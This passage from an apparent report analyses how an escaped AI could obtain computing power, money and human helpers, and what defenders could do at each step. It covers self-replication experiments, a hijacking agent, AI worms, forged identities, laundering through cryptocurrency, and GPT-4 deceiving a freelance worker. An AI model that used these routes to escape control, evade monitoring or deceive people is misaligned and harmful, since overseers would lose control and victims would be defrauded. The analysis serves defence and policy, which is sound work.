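Sudden theft on this scale should be easy to detect. If a customer's bill rises from $500 a day to $100,000, even simple software can raise an alarm, and the provider can ask the customer whether the spending is genuine. In one of Mandiant's cases, hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before someone revoked the stolen credentials. An automatic spending limit could have stopped them sooner, but a strict limit will sometimes cut off an honest business on an unusually busy day.

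A rogue AI that stole only small amounts of computing would be harder to catch. If a company spends $10 million a month on computing, the AI could run 64 processors on the company's account and add less than 2% to the bill. The provider would have little reason to question such a small increase, so the company's own staff or AI would have to notice machines that nobody there had ordered.

A rogue AI might not have to steal anything itself, because it could buy access to AI models from underground sellers, who have no interest in checking who their customers are. Google found underground shops selling this access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) describes another underground market that took cryptocurrency and PayPal for stolen access to more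 than 30 AI providers.

### The "Skynet" agent

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an attack program that runs on other people's AI models and has an autonomous mode its operators called "Skynet". A rogue AI could copy the way the program is designed to get computing power, although the program isn't itself a rogue AI, because people built it, launched it and chose its goals.

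Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. During the summer, the operators sent it their full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the instructions were to look for new targets, steal data and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. With a hijacked model, the owner would pay the computing bill, and the operators would stay anonymous and avoid bans on their own accounts.

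The program can use stolen access to find more. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's description of a design "meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next". This is close to bootstrapping, but the proceeds go to human criminals.

It is unclear how well the program works. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes that the decoy never ran the attackers' tools. Symantec didn't report the number of real victims. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people looking for open AI services or trying stolen keys. These requests show that many people want free access to AI, but they don't measure Skynet's success.

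There are plenty of open services to find. In early 2026, the security firms SentinelLabs and Censys counted 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting AI models, according to Infobae. The servers were in 130 countries, and about half could take automated actions as well as write text. Ollama doesn't require a password by default. Adding one would take little effort and no AI, but each owner has to do it.

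An agent like Skynet could spread by copying very little data. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that some agents consist of a few text files and a program that sends requests to an outside model. Copying the files is enough to make another agent, without moving terabytes of weights. However, the copy can only be as capable as the model it uses. If that model belongs to a commercial provider, the provider can refuse the agent's requests or revoke its API key. An escaped frontier model still has to find somewhere to put its weights to make more copies of itself.

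### Copying a model onto a hacked machine

In May 2026, Palisade tested whether models could break into a computer and install a working copy of a model there without human help. Each attempt involved a machine holding the model's files and a target running a deliberately flawed web application. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

Among the open-weight models, the small Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude and GPT models had to copy Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. These rates exclude attempts in which the model refused the task, as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did in 77 of 124.

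Palisade also tested a chain of copies, starting with one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the next copied itself to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, with no human involvement after the start.

The researchers made the agent's task easier by giving it the address of a target with a single simple flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The target also had a suitable processor and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think the hardest step in practice would be finding such machines, because few servers on the internet have the necessary processors. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the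 test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the agent to do worse on a business network with even moderate monitoring.

Another objection is that a language model is too large to move around unnoticed. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that copying a full model isn't like spreading a small worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate itself yet because it would take too many resources.

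How much the size of the transfer helps defenders spot a model copying itself depends on the model and the network. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can carry in 16 minutes. That much data would stand out if it suddenly arrived at a small shop's web server, but AI companies move files of that size every day. Air and colleagues add that their agents used several transfer methods, so defenders couldn't rely on looking for one pattern. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, which would look like the start of an ordinary AI project. An escaped model whose weights weren't public couldn't do this, and if its weights took up five terabytes, it would have to send about 42 times as much data for each copy.

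Defenders would also have to act quickly. Each copy in the experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to figures cited by Air and colleagues. A monitor that stopped unexplained large transfers within ten minutes could interrupt a copy before it finished.

### A worm that carries its own AI

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere tested a worm, or self-spreading program, on a larger and more varied network. Traditional worms rely on a fixed list of flaws, so defenders can stop them by fixing everything on the list. The researchers' worm uses a language model to plan a different attack for each machine.

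The worm's model is small enough to run on one GPU. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. It also spread to machines without one, including simple connected devices, which sent their queries to the infected GPU machines. Defenders would have to find every machine hosting the model, because removing one wouldn't stop the rest.

The test network had 33 machines, a mix of Linux machines, Windows machines and connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. It also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended, by reading published security advisories while it ran. Organizations that take weeks to install fixes would be exposed to a worm like this even if it used an old model.

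Guan and colleagues had put common, real weaknesses on every machine, so the results don't show what share of a typical company's machines the worm could infect. They also gave the worm no tools for hiding, which made it less dangerous than it might have been. It spread to about one machine every eight hours, whereas the WannaCry worm of 2017 reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days. A security team that was watching would have had time to isolate the infected machines.

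### Fifteen television boxes

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether AI could spread on hardware that hardly anyone monitors. Two of its researchers, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, looked at cheap connected devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes and smart ovens. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* describes the three experiments they ran.

Zhou and Freeman first linked 15 TV boxes, which cost about 5,000 rupees each, to work as one computer. The boxes could run Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, but only very slowly.

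In another test, a small model with nine billion parameters had to get an AI running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, ranging from small circuit boards to desktop computers. This matters because connected devices vary so much that a human programmer would have to adapt ordinary malware to many of them separately.

The last experiment tested the whole process on eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, copied itself to all eight in four of five attempts and to seven in the other. Most of the other models failed nearly every time. The researchers had removed some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2 is also far too large to run on a few TV boxes, and the models small enough to run on them struggled to complete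 the whole process.

Anthropic projected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, one could be capable of replicating by the end of 2026. It didn't demonstrate an AI running on household devices, and until one spreads outside a simulation, this is an extrapolation about ability. The projection also doesn't address whether anyone would launch such a model or whether one would try to spread on its own.

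### What slow hardware can and can't do

If a group of 15 TV boxes produced one token every two seconds, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens to plan one step of an attack would need about five and a half hours for that step. A data-center GPU could run the same model hundreds of times faster. Defenders with ordinary servers could notice the attack, discuss it and change the passwords while the agent was still planning its next step.

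More boxes would add more slow copies without making each one much faster. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a botnet that included more than 1.8 million Android devices. In groups of 15, that many TV boxes could run 120,000 copies of the Gemma model. The copies could help with jobs that split into many small parts, such as trying weak passwords or writing to potential victims. They would be much worse at jobs that need one long chain of reasoning.

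A leading model could barely run on such devices. If each box could spare one gigabyte of memory, a five-terabyte model would need 5,000 of them. Data would have to travel between thousands of homes for every token, and the model could stop whenever someone unplugged a box. An escaped frontier model might instead run small open-weight models on the devices as helpers, but they would be less capable and might not share its goals.

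Slow hardware could still let a rogue AI survive. Copies on TV boxes could wait for months, keep a list of stolen passwords and try again to get cloud access whenever a provider closed their accounts. Defenders would then have limited the AI's computing power without getting rid of it.

Whether they could get rid of it depends on how fast they clean up. Zhou and Freeman expect this kind of AI to double its numbers only every few days. They also cite experience with Mirai, a botnet of household devices. When internet providers quarantined infected homes, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody told the customers. If the same clean-up rates applied to an AI, and removals and new infections continued at steady rates, quarantine would shrink the population only if its doubling time without any clean-up was longer than about 3.8 days. Without notices to customers,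 the threshold would be about 7.2 days. The comparison is rough, because an AI might reinfect cleaned devices or learn to avoid detection. But it suggests that if the AI doubled every five days, quarantine could shrink a population that would otherwise keep growing.

### Why nobody guards these devices

A cloud provider can switch off its own machines, but no company has the same control over household devices. The owner of an infected TV box may not notice a problem if it still plays films. The manufacturer has already been paid, and an off-brand company may never have planned to release updates. People harmed by the device usually live somewhere else and can't make the owner fix it.

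Internet providers are in the best position to help, because they can see the traffic and block it. But traffic from a small model may not look unusual. Compressed to four bits per parameter, Gemma4-26B-A4B takes up about 13 gigabytes. If it were split across 15 boxes, each would download less than one gigabyte, which is smaller than many films. Attacks on other networks would be easier to recognize. Blocking a household also leads to support calls and angry customers, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

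Comparable AI could make this work cheaper. An internet provider's AI could identify which device was probably infected, phone the customer and explain how to reset it, so the company wouldn't need thousands of extra support staff. In most countries, the company still couldn't legally break into the device to repair it.

Governments can reduce the number of easy targets by regulating manufacturers. The UK has banned companies from selling connected devices with default passwords, and Zhou and Freeman recommend better default security more widely. Such rules take years to have their full effect because people keep using the devices they already own.

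## Getting and moving money: identity checks, monitoring and cryptocurrency

Renting 64 H100s costs about $3,800 to $6,100 a day, so a rogue AI that doesn't steal its computing power needs an income and somewhere to keep the money. A bank could stop the AI when it applies for an account or later, when it moves money.

### Opening an account

A person who opens a bank account online usually photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video. Software checks that the document looks genuine, that the face matches the photograph on it, and that a live person is in front of the camera. The bank compares the customer's details with outside records, such as credit files, and searches sanctions lists for the name. If the customer is a company, the bank also asks about its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

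AI has made identity documents much easier to forge. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, warned that criminals had opened accounts using identities that banks suspected were AI-generated, then used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. Banks often caught the forgeries only when they re-examined the documents later. FinCEN gave no figures for how often forgeries succeed.

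*Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, by FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, describes "hybrid" identities that combine a victim's information with a suspect's. A real person's name and date of birth match the credit file, and the applicant's own face matches the selfie. A rogue AI has no face, but it could generate one and produce a video of it. FinCEN describes applicants who use webcam plugins to play a prepared video, or who claim technical problems to avoid a live check. The AI might not have to make the forgeries itself, because criminals sell "synthetic identity kits" with video avatars, cloned voices and biometric data, according to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*.

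A bank's AI has an advantage over a single forger because it can compare each application with all the earlier ones. In one of FATF's cases, a bank became suspicious of a company's payments and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background closely resembled one in a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. A rogue AI trying to open a hundred accounts would need a hundred forgeries with nothing suspicious in common.

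Outside records are harder to fake than pictures. An article from ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, recommends checking government registers, credit bureaus and phone companies together, because a forger would then need consistent records in several independent databases. Many passports also contain a chip with data that the issuing government has digitally signed. A phone can check the signature in seconds, and even a capable image generator can't produce a valid one. The AI would need a real passport, and probably a real person to go with it. Banks can't require this of everyone, because many honest customers have no passport.

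The remaining checks would do less to stop a rogue AI. It can choose a name that isn't on any sanctions list and register a company with an invented or hired owner. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies from reporting their owners to a new national register, which left banks with less information for checking who a company says its owner is.

The AI could also avoid all of these checks by taking over an account that someone else had opened. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes specialized dark-web markets that sell bank accounts and tools for getting around one-time passwords. To catch a takeover, the bank has to notice that someone else is using the account, for example because the device and pattern of activity suddenly change.

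### How often identity checks fail

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested how often commercial identity-checking systems accepted fakes and turned away genuine users. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven document-checking systems accepted too many fakes to meet even the lower of the department's two standards. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

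The best system did far better, accepting 0.88% of fakes and rejecting 3.15% of genuine documents, according to *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* by Microblink, which makes the system. After an earlier test of 12 systems, the department kept the detailed results secret to avoid helping fraudsters, although an official told a reporter that the error rates were "quite large", according to Biometric Update. The department also advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10%, a threshold that would still let a system accept nearly one fake in ten. Biometric Update says this advice is now part of a federal identity standard.

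Software is better at comparing faces than at judging documents. Ten of 16 systems met all of the department's minimum standards for matching a selfie to an ID, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But when the impostor was demographically similar to the person on the document, the median system's false-match rate was 11 times higher. A rogue AI with many stolen identities could exploit this by picking people demographically similar to its invented face. One vendor, Shufti, though, reported only 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts.

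Tests of systems that check for a live person gave mixed results. Passive systems analyze an image without asking the customer to do anything. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* found that only one of 12 passive systems met the standard for stopping attacks, and it let 1.7% of them through. Active systems ask the customer to do something, such as turn their head. One of the six tested stopped every attack but turned away about 6% of genuine users. These tests covered fakes presented to a camera, such as a mask or a picture on a screen. A rogue AI would more likely feed its video straight into the software, which calls for a different defense.

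A low error rate protects a bank from one attempt much better than it protects the industry from many. Suppose a rogue AI applies to 20 banks with a different forged document each time, and the document check is the only obstacle. If each bank's system accepts 13.8% of fakes, the AI has a 95% chance of getting at least one account. At 5.7%, roughly the rate of the second-best system, its chance is still 69%. At 0.88%, it falls to 16%. More attempts would raise all these chances, though each failure would leave a forgery that banks could study and share. The best available checks therefore make a large difference, but only if the banks with worse ones adopt them too.

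### Watching the money

Once an account is open, software flags unusual payments, and a person reviews each alert and decides whether to report it to the authorities. In the United States, a bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it detects suspicious activity, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. The report doesn't freeze the money. A bank can refuse a payment or close an account, but it usually needs a court order or another legal power to hold a customer's money for long. In the UK, a bank that asks the authorities for permission to go ahead with a suspicious payment may have to wait seven working days for an answer, and if they refuse, investigators get another 31 days.

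FinCEN's warning signs include many rapid payments from a new account, apparent coordination between similar accounts, and withdrawals straight after deposits, especially to places where the money is hard to recover. An AI can read this advice too. FATF expects criminals to train models on normal payments, such as payrolls, and then copy the patterns of those payments. It also describes AI agents that spread small payments over hundreds of accounts belonging to "mules", people who let others use their accounts. These are scenarios, although FATF says several draw on real cases.

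A patient rogue AI that earned money by writing software and spent it on cloud computing might have little to hide from its bank, because its account would look like that of a small technology company. Banks monitor payments mainly to find money from crime, and this money would come from ordinary work. The only thing wrong with the account would be the false identity, and the bank would have to discover that through checks that weren't triggered by the payments.

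Comparable AI could let banks and cloud providers ask such questions cheaply. A bank's AI could call the clients of thousands of small software companies to find out whether anyone had met the owners, then ask again six months later. The rogue AI would have to keep its story consistent with its own records and other people's for all that time. However, many honest freelancers have never met their clients either, and some would move to a bank that asked fewer questions.

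### How much criminal money the system stops

Under the existing system, authorities intercept little criminal money. In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that authorities seized or froze well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) estimated that authorities in the European Union provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and permanently confiscated 1.1%.

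Ronald Pol, who studies anti-money-laundering policy, calculated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the policy affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance cost more than a hundred times the amount recovered. One reply is that counting seizures leaves out much of the benefit. Some criminals never get an account, others pay launderers a large share of their income, and bank records help convict people whose money is long gone. The totals are also uncertain because nobody has a reliable count of criminal income. In a 2018 article, Levi, Reuter and Halliday had already questioned whether anyone could evaluate the system without better data.

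Given these objections, 0.1% is a poor estimate of a rogue AI's chance of losing its money. Most of the criminals in these figures also had advantages that an escaped AI lacks, such as real names, cash businesses and sometimes a friendly banker. But the figures are evidence that banks don't currently keep determined criminals out of the financial system, and losing 2% of its income to seizures would barely affect a rogue AI.

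Part of the problem is the number of alerts. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for US banks, surveyed 19 of them in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so 96% of alerts led to no report. Among the banks that kept records, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Europol found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of reports further.

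AI can improve the alerts. Project Aurora, a 2023 trial by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, tested whether monitoring works better when banks combine their data. A launderer may send money through five banks in three countries, so each bank sees only a payment in and a payment out. The trial compared ordinary rules at separate banks with machine learning that used privacy-protecting techniques to analyze the whole network of payments. The combined approach detected up to three times as many laundering schemes and cut false alarms by up to 80%. However, the data was synthetic and the researchers had planted the schemes, so the trial didn't show how well the method would find a scheme nobody had thought of.

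HSBC has reported similar gains with real customers. It said in 2024 that a system it developed with Google found two to four times as much financial crime as its old one, with 60% fewer false alarms. The figures are HSBC's own and cover activity it considered suspicious, not crimes proven in court.

Better detection at banks would give the police more reports to investigate. If banks filed twice as many good reports and the police investigated the same number as before, the share investigated would halve. Banks can also close accounts on their own suspicions, which might be enough against a rogue AI because losing the account would hinder it more than the threat of prison would. But an AI that loses an account at one bank can apply to another, and privacy law in many countries limits what the first bank may tell the second.

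### North Korea's remote workers

North Korean programmers are probably the nearest human equivalent of a rogue AI looking for a job. International sanctions bar North Koreans from most foreign employment, so thousands apply for remote jobs under false or stolen identities and send most of their wages to the government. A UN panel of experts estimated in March 2024 that they earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. At the rental prices above, even $250 million would pay to run about 110 to 180 copies of a model all year if each copy needs 64 H100s.

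The workers succeeded even though governments knew about the scheme and had warned employers. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains other businesses' employees to resist hackers, disclosed that it had hired one of them. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen American identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 noticed when the new employee's company laptop began loading malware, and it isolated the machine about 25 minutes later. The laptop monitoring worked where the hiring checks had failed, but it would not have flagged a worker who only did the job.

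KnowBe4 had sent the laptop to an American address, where a helper was supposed to plug it in so that the worker could control it from abroad. Many of the workers depend on such "laptop farms". Christina Chapman, who ran one from her home in Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. According to the US Justice Department, her scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Investigators took more than 90 computers from her home.

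Chapman was useful because parts of the job had to happen in the United States. Employers shipped computers only to a domestic address, and their security software was set up for employees to connect from there. Chapman also received wages in her own bank accounts and passed the money on overseas, so the banks were dealing with a real American whose genuine identity document would have passed even a good forgery detector.

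Helpers also make a scheme easier to shut down. When investigators searched one house, they disrupted dozens of jobs, and they could question Chapman about who had given the instructions. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Employers have found technical clues too. Amazon said in December 2025 that it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. It became suspicious of one administrator whose keystrokes took over 110 milliseconds to arrive, too long for someone typing in the United States.

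A rogue AI would face some of the same difficulties and could avoid others. It could hold many jobs at once and speak flawless English in every interview. It could look for freelance work that doesn't require a company laptop, though freelance platforms check identities too. But North Korea's scheme has a government behind it, thousands of workers and years of experience, and a newly escaped AI would start with none of these. The scheme is good evidence that employers and banks can't keep out a determined impostor, but weaker evidence of how much one impostor could earn alone.

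### Wallets, exchanges and freezes

Cryptocurrency lets a rogue AI hold money without a bank. A wallet is essentially a secret key, a very long number that lets its holder send money from a matching address. Software can generate one in a fraction of a second, and nobody checks who will use it. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) argue that cryptocurrency could make harm by AI unusually hard to stop, because generally no intermediary can hold or reverse a payment.

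Companies control the points where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money. Exchanges that trade it for dollars usually have to check their customers. Some wallet companies also keep their customers' keys and can lock them out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that in the US, FinCEN regulates businesses that exchange virtual currency but not people who only use it. US rules have made this distinction since 2013. An agent that holds its own key and pays other agents directly may never deal with a regulated business.

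Companies can also control money through stablecoins, which are tokens that keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Most stablecoins depend on an issuer that holds reserves in banks. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze the tokens at an address, and they do so when sanctions authorities ask. According to the survey, new systems for payments between agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, because software needs predictable prices as much as people do. Stablecoins are therefore the most convenient money for a rogue AI, but issuers such as Tether and Circle can freeze them.

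An issuer has to freeze the tokens before the AI trades them for a currency that no company can freeze, such as bitcoin or ether, which it can do within minutes on a decentralized exchange. Marino and Juels list other ways around the controls, including exchanges with lax checks and "mixers", which combine many people's coins to hide where each came from. Europol reports that criminals increasingly use hard-to-trace coins and offshore mixers. FATF has also warned about stablecoins in wallets that no company manages, according to *FATF Publications* (2026) from Singapore's Ministry of Law.

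Stolen cryptocurrency can be hard to recover even when it can be traced. In February 2025, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. The public record of transactions let anyone watch the money move, and Bybit offered rewards for help in stopping it. In April Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 68.57% of the money was still traceable and 27.59% could no longer be traced, while companies had frozen only 3.84%.

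A thief would struggle to spend $1.5 billion quietly. A rogue AI wouldn't have this problem at first, because a few thousand dollars a day would attract much less attention. But people may look harder for an escaped AI than for an ordinary thief, and blockchain records never disappear. If investigators identified one of the rogue AI's wallets, another capable AI could help them trace past payments from it to the businesses that received them, including whoever rented computers to the rogue AI.

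Operating without a bank can also hurt an AI. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that accidentally sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of $100. Another agent, AIxbt, lost about $100,000 when an attacker fed it malicious instructions. Neither had a bank that could reverse the payment. A rogue AI would also be an attractive target for human thieves, because it could not easily report a theft to the police.

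### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, the paper on agents that pay their own costs, and the survey disagree less than they seem to about how much a wallet adds to an agent's autonomy. The survey distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the ability to resist shutdown, and notes that a wallet adds neither. A wallet only lets an agent make payments without a person's approval, which the agent could also do through an ordinary bank's software.

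*Self-Sovereign Agent* largely accepts this point. It describes four levels of independence for an AI agent. At the first, the agent depends on a person for money and computers. At the second, it covers its own costs, but its host can still switch it off. At the third, it pays for copies of itself in other places, and at the fourth, it also changes its methods when companies find ways to stop it. The wallet matters mainly because it could pay for the copies at the third level.

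An agent can reach the second level only if its expected income covers its costs, including those of failed attempts. The paper cites a developer's report that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. It also cites a system that costs about $1 an hour to run, or about $168 a week if used continuously, so such an agent would barely break even. A model on 64 H100s would need roughly $27,000 to $43,000 a week for processors alone.

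The paper's main evidence that agents can't yet earn a reliable income is out of date. It cites a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, but in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The ability to do the work is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a leading model, though it would still have to find clients, get paid and compete with everyone else selling the same model's work.

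For the third level, new copies have to start faster than defenders remove existing ones. Suppose each copy earns enough to start another every eight days, and providers close each copy's account after ten days on average. The population grows, and switching off individual copies only slows the growth. If better detection cuts the ten days to five, the population shrinks. A cryptocurrency wallet helps a copy fund the next one sooner, but it doesn't affect how long accounts stay open, which depends on the companies that own the computers.

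The survey cites tests in which models from 2025 could rent servers but struggled especially with identity checks. A current model might do better, but the finding supports the survey's view that cryptocurrency solves only part of the problem. *Self-Sovereign Agent* answers the general objection by saying that central control by companies and governments will affect how common such agents are but won't prevent them from existing. This amounts to predicting a limit on their numbers, and it leaves open whether enough would survive to do much harm.

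Marino and Juels propose safeguards including spending limits, wallets that need a second signature from a person, and switches that disable a program on a blockchain. The survey, which Juels co-edited, suggests similar limits. These safeguards would help against an agent that makes a mistake with its owner's wallet. A rogue AI could create another wallet without them, so the controls that matter are the ones other businesses apply when it tries to exchange or spend its money.

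### From a theft to a month of computing

Suppose a rogue AI steals the login to a small company's bank account and takes $10,000 to pay for computing. It first sends the money to an account it opened under a false name, then uses the money to buy cryptocurrency.

| Step | Who could stop it | What might give the AI away |
|---|---|---|
| The money leaves the company's account | The company's bank | A new recipient, device or location |
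| It reaches the false account | The receiving bank | A forged document, or a large payment into a new account |
| The AI sends it to an exchange and buys stablecoins | The exchange | False customer details, or a name that doesn't match |
| The coins move to the AI's own wallet | The stablecoin issuer | A fraud report that names the wallet |
| The AI pays for processors | The computing provider | False customer details, or coins that lead back to the theft |

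If fees and losses from moving the money came to 15%, the AI would have $8,500. Renting two H100s costs about $3,600 to $5,800 a month, so it could run a medium-sized open-weight model and save the rest. The full $8,500 would rent 64 H100s for only 33 to 53 hours. To keep a leading model running on those 64 H100s, the AI would need 14 to 22 successful thefts of this size every month.

If each of the five companies in the table stopped a quarter of the attempts that reached it, about 24% would succeed (0.75⁵), and the AI would need roughly 60 to 90 attempts a month. If each stopped half, only 3% would succeed, and the AI would need about 450 to 700. Moderate improvements at every step would together make a large difference, as Buterin argued about defenses against disease. The failed attempts would also warn the banks. But the companies' chances of stopping an attempt aren't independent. A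 convincing false identity could satisfy the bank, the exchange and the provider, and an AI that found one working combination would use it again.

The AI could also avoid both banks and the exchange by stealing cryptocurrency directly and renting from a provider that accepted it. With the same chance of failure at each of the two remaining steps, 56% of attempts would succeed. If the AI stole bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer to freeze them, only the provider could stop it.

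That provider could check the payment at almost no cost. Tracing services already label addresses connected to known thefts, and software can compare an incoming payment with them in seconds. The check works only if the victim has reported the theft and the AI hasn't hidden where the coins came from, and it wouldn't flag coins that the AI had earned. A provider that rejected the payment would also lose a paying customer, so some providers probably won't check unless the law requires them to.

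## Persuading and deceiving people

A rogue AI that can't pass a bank's identity check could look for a person who can. People could also give it passwords, rent servers for it or send it money. The defenses depend on whether the person has been tricked, is doing what looks like an ordinary job, or wants to help.

### Three ways to use a person

An AI could trick someone into a single harmful act, such as making a payment or typing a password into a fake website. Victims often realize their mistake within days, but by then the AI has the money or password. Defenders therefore need a way to prevent the harm after the victim has made the mistake, such as having the bank hold the payment.

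A rogue AI could also hire someone who doesn't know that the employer is an AI. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. A person hired to collect a parcel or set up a server might never notice anything wrong, because the work is real and the pay arrives. Scam warnings would do little for this worker, so somebody has to check the employer. Freelance platforms could start by checking employers whose jobs involve workers lending their identities, such as by opening an account or hosting a laptop, as helpers did for North Korea's remote workers.

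Finally, some people might help an AI knowingly, for money or because they sympathize with it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Complaining online is much less serious than hiding a server, but the reaction shows that people can become attached to a particular model. Scam detectors wouldn't catch willing helpers, because nobody is deceiving them. Defenders would have to rely on laws against helping, limits on what one employee can do alone, and people who report what they know. Larger groups are harder to keep secret. If each of 20 helpers had a 5% chance of going to the police in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%.

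### How persuasive AI has become

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults, who each talked to one model about one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

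The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to persuade people with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive. A rogue AI might therefore persuade people without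 lying, in which case fact-checkers would have nothing to correct.

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Yudkowsky asked whether defensive AI could help people with AI-induced psychosis, and this study is some of the best evidence that it could help people who have already been misled. But the participants had agreed to discuss their beliefs and were not psychotic. In 2026 Costello and others reported that language models can talk people into believing conspiracy theories too.

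By 2026, AI was more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

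The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with practically no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. How much they felt the other side had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

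The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A rogue AI that needed someone's help for a year would probably have to keep talking to them.

### From opinions to actions

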